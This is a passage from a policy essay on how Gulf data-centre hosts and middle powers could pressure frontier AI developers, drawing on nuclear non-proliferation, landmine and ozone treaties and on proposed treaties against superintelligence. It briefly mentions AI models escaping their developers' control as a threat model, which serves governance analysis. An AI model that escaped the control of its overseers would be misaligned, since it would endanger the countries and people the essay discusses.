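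The American companies' main fixed asset would be their chips, which lose value fast. If each year's new chips did 40 per cent more work for the same power and Washington stopped issuing licences, then after three years a Gulf campus with its original chips would do only 36 per cent as much work as a newly equipped one of the same size. An oil well loses no comparable value when its owner falls out with the country whose companies drilled it. In this respect, data centres resemble some manufacturing industries more than they resemble Aramco. Stephen Kobrin, a political scientist who tested Vernon's idea on manufacturing in the 1980s, found that hosts did not generally gain power over time in industries where the technology kept changing and the foreign company controlled it.

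A host country would have the most power soon after new chips arrived. It could cut the electricity or take over the building, and no export rule could recover the chips. The damage would depend on how easily the developer could move the work. If it has spare chips in another data centre, a developer can start another copy of a finished model there within hours, and it can resume an interrupted training run from the last saved point. If every other data centre is full, work from Abu Dhabi can move only by displacing other work.

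To apply the target's test from the first section, suppose that a gigawatt of computing is worth $10 billion a year to developers and takes two years to replace. Losing the first 200 megawatts would then cost them $4 billion, and losing the full Emirati campus would cost $100 billion. If Saudi Arabia joined in with six gigawatts, the loss would reach $220 billion, still less than the $300 billion that the risky step was worth in that section's example. If replacement took three years, the loss would be $330 billion and the threat could work. The Gulf states would first have to finish building the data centres, fill them with American chips and agree to act together.

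Washington may also restrict what runs in Gulf data centres. Egan recommends keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies and offering other partners computing power below that level. A Gulf host would then mostly run finished models. Shutting them down could cost a developer revenue but could not interrupt the training of a dangerous model.

### What the Iran war changed

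The war that began in February 2026 reached data centres within days. Amazon said that drones had struck two of its sites in the UAE and that another strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. It advised customers to move their work to other regions. The strikes took away computing capacity, as a Gulf government could threaten to do, and Amazon's advice suggests that it saw moving as a practical response, at least for ordinary cloud computing.

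Iran also named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target. In September Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plans (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) says that a network of smaller, reinforced sites will replace the single ten-square-mile campus. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that work continued during the war after the builders had taken steps to protect their staff, and Humain said its own plans were on schedule.

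Investors also stayed in the region. MGX closed its fund $4 billion above target four months after the war began. But the new sites will cost more to build, and developers have a stronger reason to keep spare capacity elsewhere, which would weaken a host's threat. The UAE also depends more than before on American air defences so, like Taiwan and South Korea, it would be threatening the country that helps to protect it.

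### What Gulf governments have sought

Gulf governments have mostly bargained for a larger part in the AI industry, including chips and data centres on their own soil. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, hopes to sell AI services abroad, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. OpenAI announced in 2025 that the UAE would make ChatGPT available nationwide. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both see AI as a way to earn money when oil no longer brings in enough.

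The Gulf side also accepted conditions. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The UAE has since signed Pax Silica. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists alignment with one of the AI superpowers among four strategies for middle powers, and the UAE has plainly chosen it.

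When MGX joined Anthropic's funding round in May, it said it was excited to support the company's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" (The National, 2026). Interpretability research studies how a model produces its answers. The statement closely follows Anthropic's announcement, which named the same research as one use of the money, so MGX was endorsing a plan Anthropic already had. G42 and Microsoft have also set up a foundation in Abu Dhabi to promote responsible AI.

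MGX is better placed than most investors to ask for more, because it owns shares in competitors. Suppose that Anthropic pauses to run more tests, and $200 billion of its value passes to OpenAI. An investor that owns 1 per cent of both companies loses $2 billion on Anthropic but gains $2 billion on OpenAI, while an investor in Anthropic alone has no such gain. MGX could therefore ask all the developers it invests in to run the same test before each large training run, and it would have less to fear than their founders if one of them fell behind. But competitors that slow down together at a shared investor's request could face antitrust claims. MGX also owns only about 1 per cent of Anthropic, and could not make the company agree.

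A host country such as the UAE could stop short of a shutdown and require any company training a large model on its territory to report the training run and admit inspectors. Developers could comply without losing any chips, and Washington would find inspections harder than a shutdown to portray as an attack on American industry. If the first large data centres in the Gulf open with such a rule in force, it might also become normal there.

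The Gulf governments' interests explain much of why they have not pressed for such terms. They profit when developers grow quickly. They also need licences for every new generation of chips, and American officials could delay those at any time. An Emirati demand would also meet suspicion in the United States. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) has already attacked Anthropic for accepting a "repressive dictatorship" as a part-owner. A developer could present even a sensible safety rule it disliked as interference by an autocracy.

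Competition between the hosts adds to the difficulty, because a developer that disliked Emirati inspectors could build in Saudi Arabia. In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator published a draft law for "data embassies", data centres in the kingdom that would operate under the law of a foreign country. The proposal would attract customers by giving up some of the legal authority Saudi Arabia would need to inspect these data centres.

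## Nuclear precedents: the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Ban Treaty

Most countries have no chip factory, sovereign wealth fund or large market to withhold from an AI developer. Countries without nuclear weapons have faced a similar lack of leverage since the 1960s, and have tried two ways of restraining the nuclear powers. They struck a bargain with those powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and later outlawed nuclear weapons without the powers' agreement in the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, known as the Ban Treaty.

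### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines nuclear-weapon states as those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. The treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, have nuclear weapons, as does North Korea.

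In Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the non-nuclear states promise not to make nuclear weapons or accept them from anyone. Article III requires them to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check that no nuclear material goes into weapons. In return, Article IV recognises their right to nuclear power and provides for "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Article X lets a state leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests in danger.

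It is hard to show that a government has failed to negotiate in good faith, as Article VI requires, whereas inspectors can check whether a country has diverted uranium. Article VI also sets no deadline. Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* reports that most participants at the second review conference, in 1980, held that the nuclear powers had not met their obligations.

The non-nuclear states had leverage over the terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because many of them could have built a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. West Germany, Japan and Italy had the industry to build them, and Sweden had done years of weapons research. The United States and the Soviet Union were so eager to keep these countries from going nuclear that they drafted the treaty together in the middle of the Cold War.

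The nuclear powers kept a veto over amendments, but they could not make the treaty permanent at the outset because Italy and other states objected. Article X instead called for a conference after 25 years, where a simple majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period or periods. No nuclear power could veto that decision.

### Withholding the extension in 1995

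The conference on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened in New York in April 1995, with 175 of the 178 parties present. The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted an indefinite extension without conditions. If a majority of 90 states preferred a 25-year extension, those four would have to seek another extension in 2020.

The nuclear powers made some concessions before the conference began. In January the United States stopped asking for a right to leave a future test-ban treaty after ten years, and on 6 April Britain and France gave up the exceptions they had wanted. Each of the five powers also made a declaration about not using nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members, which the Security Council noted on 11 April. The approaching vote probably helped, though the end of the Cold War had already made such concessions easier to make.

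The non-nuclear states were divided over how long to extend the treaty. Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), a disarmament research group's account, counts 78 states that backed indefinite extension in the 116 opening speeches. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, met in Indonesia during the conference to unite behind renewals every 25 years. Benin and other African members refused, and the meeting ended without a common position. Mexico, under heavy American pressure, amended its own proposal to accept indefinite extension. Canada collected 104 sponsors, a comfortable majority, for a resolution to make the treaty permanent.

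The nuclear powers could probably have won a vote at that point. They kept bargaining because many of their supporters feared that the treaty would lose authority if a majority forced indefinite extension on the rest. South Africa favoured indefinite extension but never signed Canada's resolution, so its support stayed conditional on what else the conference agreed. It drafted a set of principles, and the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, negotiated them with about 25 delegations. On 11 May the conference adopted a package without a vote.

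NTI's *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (1995) reproduces the terms of the extension. The treaty became permanent, and in exchange the parties promised to complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests "no later than 1996", to begin talks on ending production of the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, and to hold more thorough reviews. The nuclear powers promised "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. The Arab states, which had refused to support a permanent treaty while Israel stayed outside it, obtained a separate resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia.

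The test ban was the only commitment with a deadline. France had never accepted a deadline before, and the Acronym Institute reports that it gave way because the non-nuclear states insisted that 1996 was the least they would accept. But France and China defeated a proposal to stop testing in the meantime, and the final text included only a call for "utmost restraint".

### What became of the promises

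China exploded a nuclear device four days later. In June France announced plans for up to eight tests, and it carried out the first in September (Acronym Institute, 1995). Non-aligned governments had wanted the test ban finished by April 1995 because they expected the pressure on the nuclear powers to fade after the conference, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995).

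Negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States and China signed without ratifying, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, of more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades, and India, Pakistan and North Korea conducted all the confirmed ones. The 1995 bargain partly explains this decline, mainly for France and China, since the United States, Russia and Britain had all stopped testing by the end of 1992.

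The other promises produced less. There is still no treaty banning the production of material for nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. The non-nuclear states gained more meetings where they could raise complaints, but because the treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995, they could no longer gain leverage by threatening to withhold an extension.

The review conference of 2026 showed how little that left them. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), reporting from New York in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, wrote that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which Iran would not accept. They also found that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United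 Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the deletions, which included a call for no first use, criticism of growing arsenals and a line saying that indefinite extension did not mean indefinite possession. Over American objections, the majority kept a passage urging the powers to ratify the test ban, but the draft was never adopted. The next conference is in 2031.

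A shorter extension in 1995 would have preserved some leverage for the non-nuclear states, though perhaps not much. Indonesia and ten other states proposed that each new 25-year period begin automatically unless a majority voted against it. To carry out a threat to block renewal, the non-nuclear states would have had to end a treaty that discourages their own neighbours from building bombs, so the nuclear powers had good reason to doubt that they would.

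### A treaty without the nuclear powers

From about 2010, the Red Cross, several governments and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) focused on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, hospitals and harvests, rather than on the military balance. At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, delegates heard evidence that no country could care for the victims, and that smoke from a larger nuclear war could cause famine far from the fighting. This evidence gave countries outside the nuclear rivalry a reason to demand a say, much as the prospect of an AI catastrophe does now.

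The campaign also avoided the nuclear powers' veto. Older disarmament forums require consensus, so any nuclear power can block a text. In 2016 the UN General Assembly set up negotiations under its own rules, which allow a majority to adopt a treaty text. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Ban Treaty. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained.

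The Ban Treaty entered into force in January 2021. Its members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, host another country's weapons, or help anyone else do these things. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) counts 74 parties at the end of 2025 and 25 states that had signed but not ratified, together just over half the world's countries. The combined total had reached 101 by December 2026, according to an ICAN message in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026).

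All nine nuclear-armed states reject the Ban Treaty. None of the 33 "umbrella" states, which rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, has joined it so far.

The Ban Treaty's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), it adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. It agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but postponed creating a trust fund to pay for it. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration called nuclear deterrence a "fallacy". Agreement was easier than at the NPT conference in May partly because no state with nuclear weapons took part in the decisions.

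### Whether the Ban Treaty has had an effect

The number of nuclear warheads available for use has risen every year since the treaty was adopted, from 9,272 in 2017 to an estimated 9,745 in early 2026, an increase of 5 per cent. These figures come from Norwegian People's Aid, which supports the treaty. In March 2026 France announced the first increase in its arsenal in decades. Arsenals might have grown faster without the treaty, but no nuclear-armed government has attributed a reduction to it.

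Campaigners have had more success with investors. In January 2018 ABP, the Dutch pension fund for public employees, said it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons, even though the Dutch government had voted against the treaty. ABP cited changes in society at home and abroad. The treaty does not explicitly forbid financing, but Norwegian People's Aid interprets its ban on assistance as covering controlling stakes and loans for nuclear weapons work. Divestment probably has little effect on production, because other investors buy the shares and the manufacturers' income comes from government contracts. The EU's sustainable-finance rules classify landmines, cluster munitions and chemical and biological weapons as controversial weapons, but not nuclear weapons.

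America's allies have moved further from the Ban Treaty. A few umbrella states sent observers to its first two meetings, but none of the 31 that oppose it attended the third, in March 2025. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017 but then decided not to sign, reportedly after an American warning about defence cooperation, and it joined NATO in 2024.

The United States nevertheless seems to have thought the Ban Treaty could do harm. In October 2020, when the treaty was close to entering into force, Washington wrote to governments that had ratified it, told them they had made a "strategic error" and urged them to withdraw.

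Public opinion in allied countries is more favorable to the Ban Treaty than government policy is, though it can change quickly. Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog found in a 2020 study that about three-quarters of Japanese respondents wanted their country to join the treaty. In Germany, a majority wanted American nuclear weapons removed from the country in 2021, but a 2022 poll for the broadcaster ARD, taken after Russia invaded Ukraine, found a majority for keeping them.

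Supporters think it is too early to judge the treaty by warhead counts. They argue that governments keep nuclear weapons partly because they bring prestige and voters see them as respectable. They believe a treaty that puts these weapons in the same legal class as chemical weapons can slowly make them shameful to own, finance or host, as happened with other weapons that governments banned before all owners had given them up. Norwegian People's Aid points out that membership has grown much as the NPT's did in its early years. That comparison is too generous, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain belonged to the NPT from the start.

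Critics reply that stigma works unevenly. A campaign might persuade German voters to send American bombs home, but Russian and North Korean leaders can silence campaigners, so the treaty could weaken one side's deterrent alone. Critics also say that joining requires little of most members, because they had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. The evidence so far supports the critics on arsenals and alliances. Their argument about uneven pressure applies to AI too, since a public campaign would more easily embarrass an American developer than a Chinese one.

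### The landmine ban

Supporters of the Ban Treaty modeled much of their approach on the 1997 convention against anti-personnel landmines. Campaigners and a group of middle powers led by Canada negotiated that convention outside the forums where large states could block it. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 countries did, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants of war fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013.

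The ban also seems to have influenced the United States, which has not joined it. The United States has hardly used these mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 it promised to stop using them outside the Korean peninsula. But President Trump cancelled the promise in 2020, President Biden restored it in 2022, and in 2024 Biden agreed to send mines to Ukraine.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the convention. All five border Russia, which has used mines heavily in Ukraine. Ukraine, which could not lawfully withdraw during a war, said it was suspending the convention. Casualties had risen back above 6,000 in 2024.

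Stigma worked best against weapons that armies could do without. It did not keep even members of the landmine convention committed to the ban once they feared a neighbour that had never accepted it. The American and Chinese governments value advanced AI far more than any army values landmines, and each fears that the other will get ahead.

### New Zealand's refusal of an American warship

A single country can also refuse to take part. New Zealand's Labour Party won the 1984 election promising to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports. The United States then asked to send the USS Buchanan, a destroyer that could carry nuclear depth charges. American policy was never to confirm or deny that a ship carried nuclear weapons, so New Zealand could not establish whether this one did, and it turned the ship away in February 1985.

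New Zealand's demand was modest, but the United States could not meet it without abandoning a rule it applied worldwide. American officials also worried that Australia or Japan might copy the policy. The United States ended joint exercises, cut back intelligence sharing and, in 1986, suspended its promise to defend New Zealand, but it imposed no trade sanctions. New Zealand, a remote country with no hostile neighbour, could bear these losses, and in 1987 it wrote the ban into law.

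New Zealand was more vulnerable on trade, as a separate dispute with France showed. French agents sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland in 1985, and New Zealand imprisoned two of them. France obstructed some imports from New Zealand, whose farmers depended on European buyers. The two agents left prison in 1986 under a UN-mediated settlement.

The port ban kept nuclear weapons out of New Zealand but did not reduce the number anywhere else. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush removed nuclear weapons from American surface ships because the Soviet Union was collapsing. An American warship finally visited in 2016, after New Zealand's prime minister concluded that it carried none. The law still stands, and New Zealand eventually regained most of its friendship with Washington. A country that banned a risky AI model could likewise protect itself from some misuse at home, but the ban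 would not keep out a model that escaped its developer's control in California.

### What states without frontier AI could offer

Under the NPT, non-nuclear states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for concessions from the nuclear states. Few non-developer states could train a frontier model if they tried, so their promise not to would matter little to Washington or Beijing. France, Canada and Britain come closest to being able to offer a promise that would matter.

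That promise may become more valuable as training gets cheaper. If it costs $1 billion today to train a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, and the cost falls by two-thirds every year, it would be about $12 million after four years, which dozens of governments and many companies could afford. The developer states would then want everyone else to restrict such training, just as they once wanted West Germany to forgo the bomb. But by then the developers would already have built the first such models, and outsiders would have had no influence over how they did it.

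North Korea showed that threatening to leave the NPT could also win concessions. It gave notice in 1993, suspended it a day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 obtained a promise of two power reactors and regular fuel oil in return for freezing its nuclear programme. It left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A country alarmed by AI could similarly threaten to start its own frontier project unless the existing developers slowed down. Carrying out the threat would add another competitor to the race, increasing the danger the country wanted to reduce.

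Outsiders can now offer other kinds of abstention, such as promising not to shelter developers that move abroad to escape regulation, not to buy smuggled chips, and not to sell one developer state what another supplier is withholding for safety reasons. These promises would help an American or Chinese government that wanted to slow down but feared that others would take advantage, though they would give an unwilling government little reason to do so. A proposed treaty against superintelligence would back such promises with trade penalties. Proposals for AI benefit sharing resemble the technology clause in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

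Article III of the NPT requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily, at sites they choose. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement would require inspections only in countries without frontier developers, but inspectors would have to visit the developers to reduce the risk from frontier AI.

States would also give up more by joining an AI version of the Ban Treaty. Norwegian People's Aid finds that 152 of 197 states already comply with everything the Ban Treaty forbids, so most could sign without changing their behaviour. But their citizens and companies use AI, and a broad ban would deprive them of products they want. On the other hand, AI developers may be easier to shame than defence ministries, because they need customers and have to compete for researchers.

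AI differs from nuclear weapons most in the danger it poses to the country that builds it. Governments keep nuclear weapons because they believe the weapons make them safer, and they expect to suffer from them mainly in a war or an accident. An AI system that escaped control could harm the country that built it even without an enemy. Outsiders can therefore appeal to a developer state's own safety. This appeal has worked once with nuclear weapons. Fallout from tests in the atmosphere reached American and Soviet children as well as foreign ones, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop those tests. They gave up little, because they could continue testing underground.

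Stopping a frontier training programme would mean giving up much more. The race model in the first section shows that a danger to everyone does not slow a developer that expects its rival to carry on regardless. A developer that doubts the danger has even less reason to wait. Better evidence of the danger and a trusted way to check what rivals are doing might remove these obstacles, but a vote or treaty among outsiders would not. Sweden helped provide such a check for the test ban. In 1976, scientists from several countries acted on a Swedish proposal and began work on a worldwide network of seismic stations that could detect secret nuclear explosions. The test-ban treaty's monitoring system grew out of that work and operates today, even though the treaty is not in force.

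## A proposed treaty coalition against superintelligence

Staff at Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group, have proposed a treaty that would forbid the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all important tasks. Middle powers would found the coalition without waiting for the United States or China. The treaty would punish countries outside it, unlike the Ban Treaty, which outlaws nuclear weapons but imposes no penalty on countries that keep them.

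Amadori of ControlAI and co-authors expect a race to superintelligence to end in loss of control over AI, a war between the superpowers, or total dominance by the winner. A middle power might back one superpower and hope for good treatment afterwards, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager". They argue that even if the superpower won and kept control of its AI, the middle power could not stop it from ignoring the middle power's sovereignty. A government that doubts AI could kill everyone might therefore still join the treaty to protect its sovereignty.

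### What members would do

Members would limit their own AI research and open it to inspection. The proposal relies on other drafts for these rules, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The proposal itself focuses on how a coalition that starts without the superpowers could press them to accept such rules.

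Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement. The Netherlands or South Korea would then no longer have to impose an embargo alone, and rival suppliers inside the coalition could not take over the lost sales. Members would also restrict imports of AI services from non-members, so businesses in member countries could lose access to ChatGPT and Claude while the United States stayed out. European developers such as Mistral might win some of those customers, but they would have to obey the treaty's limits too.

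Penalties would rise as a country pursued more dangerous research, from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. The treaty would specify in advance which act brings which penalty, and all members would impose it together. A target would have to spread any retaliation over the whole coalition. The target could end the penalties by accepting inspections, which fits Pauly's advice to tie each punishment to a single demand.

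As a last resort, members could use force. They would declare that extremely dangerous AI research is an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so they could claim a right of self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and governments disagree about whether it covers attacks that have not begun. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. A treaty also can't bind states that never joined it.

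*Article XII* of the other draft is a similar clause with more safeguards. It allows "Protective Actions" against both members and outsiders, but they must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, members would first have to try other steps, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Under either text, a threat to attack data centres in a country with nuclear weapons would be hard to believe. One author of the middle-power treaty nevertheless thinks military deterrence has a good chance of working, and would be surprised if the coalition formed so quickly that it never had to use its penalties.

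### Which countries could bring the treaty into force

The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, a country could show that it was willing to join, and it would not lose trade to an embargo too small to be effective.

| Possible members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
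| EU | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada | 28% | 9% | No |
| India | 4% | 18% | No |
| EU and India | 21% | 23% | Yes |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, India | 32% | 27% | Yes |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil | 32% | 21% | Yes |
| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil | 7% | 30% | No |

The GDP shares use market exchange rates. They divide national figures from Capital.com's *largest economies in the world* by the world total from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. India's population comes from JIRCAS, a Japanese research centre. Figures for the EU as a whole and for some smaller economies are approximate. If the treaty measured GDP by purchasing power, which gives poorer countries more weight, the same coalitions would pass.

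Rich countries cannot meet the population test by themselves. The 43 economies that the IMF classes as advanced, including the United States, have 13.9 per cent of the world's people. A coalition of the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada would need about 900 million more people, which India alone could supply. Without India, adding the four most populous countries after China and the United States would be just enough, and the coalition would fall short if any one of them refused. Adding all of Latin America to the original coalition would bring it to only 17 per cent, while adding sub-Saharan Africa instead would bring it to about 24 per cent.

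India has more bargaining power over this treaty than any other country outside the race. It refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered unequal, and a ban on superintelligence would at least apply to every country. But India would have much to lose in an embargo, because it joined Pax Silica this year and its software companies earn more from American customers than from any others.

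The treaty's thresholds for entry into force measure a coalition's size, which is a poor guide to how much it can restrict the supply of AI hardware. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands together have about 7 per cent of world GDP and less than 3 per cent of world population, yet they could do more to stop American developers buying chips than a coalition several times larger. The EU and India could bring the treaty into force without Taiwan, which makes processors, or South Korea, which makes memory. Their main way to restrict hardware would then be to halt ASML's exports of chipmaking machines, which would affect developers much more slowly than cutting off processors or memory.

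### Turning one superpower against the other

The authors expect the coalition to attract members faster as it grows, because each new member makes staying outside more damaging. They predict that a superpower could eventually do its rival serious harm by joining. The superpower would escape the penalties and add its own trade measures to those against its rival, which would then be isolated and likely to join too.

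Suppose the United States and China each value continuing the race at $600 billion, and the coalition's embargo would cost each of them $150 billion a year for three years. The total of $450 billion is less than the race is worth to them, so both continue. If China joined the coalition and its measures raised the American cost to $250 billion a year, the total for the United States would be $750 billion, and it would do better to stop. China would give up $600 billion and save $450 billion, so joining would make sense only if it valued stopping the American programme at more than $150 billion. That seems likely if it was losing the race.

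The outcome in this example depends heavily on timing. If superintelligence is only one year away, the United States can and will pay $250 billion to finish it. China would foresee this and would not stop its own programme. According to the proposal, diplomatic and economic pressure could be enough if the coalition forms early, but a superpower that believes total victory is close will accept enormous temporary losses to reach it.

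Better algorithms also make an agreement harder to police. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to find groups of chips one-ninth the size after two years. Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, warns in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that within a few years the necessary resources could be too small to monitor.

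Treaties also take time. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took more than four years to enter into force. At that pace, a treaty opened today would take effect in early 2031. According to Scher and colleagues, some experts' median forecasts for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

### Trade rules in earlier treaties

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, shows how trade rules can help a treaty spread. Members had to ban imports of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chief ozone-destroying chemicals, from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They later banned CFC exports to non-members, and imports from them of refrigerators, aerosols and other goods containing CFCs. They also considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, but decided that customs officers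 could not enforce such a rule.

Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Its restrictions on trade with non-members seem to have influenced South Korea, which depended on exports and joined in 1992. China and India held out until members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. The largest producers also supported the treaty from the start. It could take effect only when its members accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, which in practice required the United States. American manufacturers expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas no AI developer has a substitute for frontier AI to sell.

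The Chemical Weapons Convention sets stricter trade rules for more dangerous chemicals. Members may not send non-members nerve agents or other chemicals that have almost no peaceful use. Since 2000, they also may not trade a second group of chemicals with non-members, including weapons ingredients that have some industrial uses. To send a non-member common industrial chemicals, such as phosgene, an exporter needs only a certificate from that country's government stating how the chemicals will be used.

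These rules gave the American chemical industry a reason to lobby for ratification. The industry warned that staying outside the convention could cost it about $600 million a year in sales, and the Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect in April 1997. But the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so the trade rules helped settle a debate over joining a ban it could already accept. The rules have not persuaded Egypt, Israel or North Korea to join. Syria joined in 2013 after the United States threatened air strikes, but it used chemical weapons again afterwards.

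Unlike either treaty, an AI coalition would have to use its trade rules against the two countries that most want the product it forbids. It would also need a way to include Taiwan, which China keeps out of most treaties. For this it could follow the Montreal Protocol, which lets members trade with a non-member that can prove it follows the rules.

### Members' reasons to defect

Leicht calls the proposal "admirably honest" about what it would take to influence frontier development from outside, but he thinks it shows that the attempt is hopeless. Middle powers would have to threaten the digital infrastructure of a country that had been their ally, with "no off-ramps" and large rewards for any member that defected. He doubts that governments already short of money and influence would commit either to a global mission. He adds that Americans would see the coalition as foreigners regulating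 their economy without asking them.

Defecting would become more rewarding as the coalition succeeded. The more the United States needed South Korean memory chips, the more it could offer Seoul in tariff cuts, weapons or access to AI. Forethought advises middle powers to use America's need for their help against China as leverage, and a coalition member could use that leverage to make its own deal with Washington. Each government would also be tempted to free-ride on the others' embargo.

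The coalition could punish defectors, and one of its proposers suggests very heavy penalties, though the first version of the plan contains none. He thinks the coalition's real protection is its leaders' belief that even the best outcome of the race would be one superpower freeing itself from all limits and dismantling their states. Leaders who believed this would not help a superpower win in exchange for lower tariffs. This is the best reply to Leicht, because Leicht assumes that members would be sacrificing their own interests for the world's. But it works only where the belief survives a change of government, and a coalition of thirty democracies would face an election somewhere every few months.

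The lack of an agreed way to end penalties is easier to fix. Members could agree to review each penalty after a year and drop it unless a majority voted to continue. This would let them abandon a failed measure together instead of waiting for one member to quit first. It would also weaken the threat, since a target might hold out until the vote.

Widespread use of the treaty's penalties could also harm older agreements. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warns that coercive, unilateral use of export controls is endangering the multilateral groups that restrict trade in weapons technology. The treaty's penalties would not be unilateral, but the United States would probably call them coercive.

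Some of the proposal's supporters are also pursuing an approach that begins with the United States. Miotti wants the country to ban superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement with other countries. Amadori has written that other governments could start the effort and the United States could take over the talks later. He reports that more than 70 British politicians have asked their prime minister to lead efforts to reach an agreement.

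### Starting from Washington and Beijing

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Their draft would put the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council, which might later admit other states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands could therefore gain a seat because it is home to ASML, a chokepoint in the chip supply chain.

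The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times that limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The draft also bans research that would make models more capable without more chips. It lets people keep using existing models.

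Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped advancing AI, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, another country would probably reach their present level in a couple of years. They expect most governments to join once they understand the danger. Members would offer security and access to AI infrastructure, and could sanction countries that refused to join. The pressure would therefore fall on middle powers, which would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment if they stayed out.

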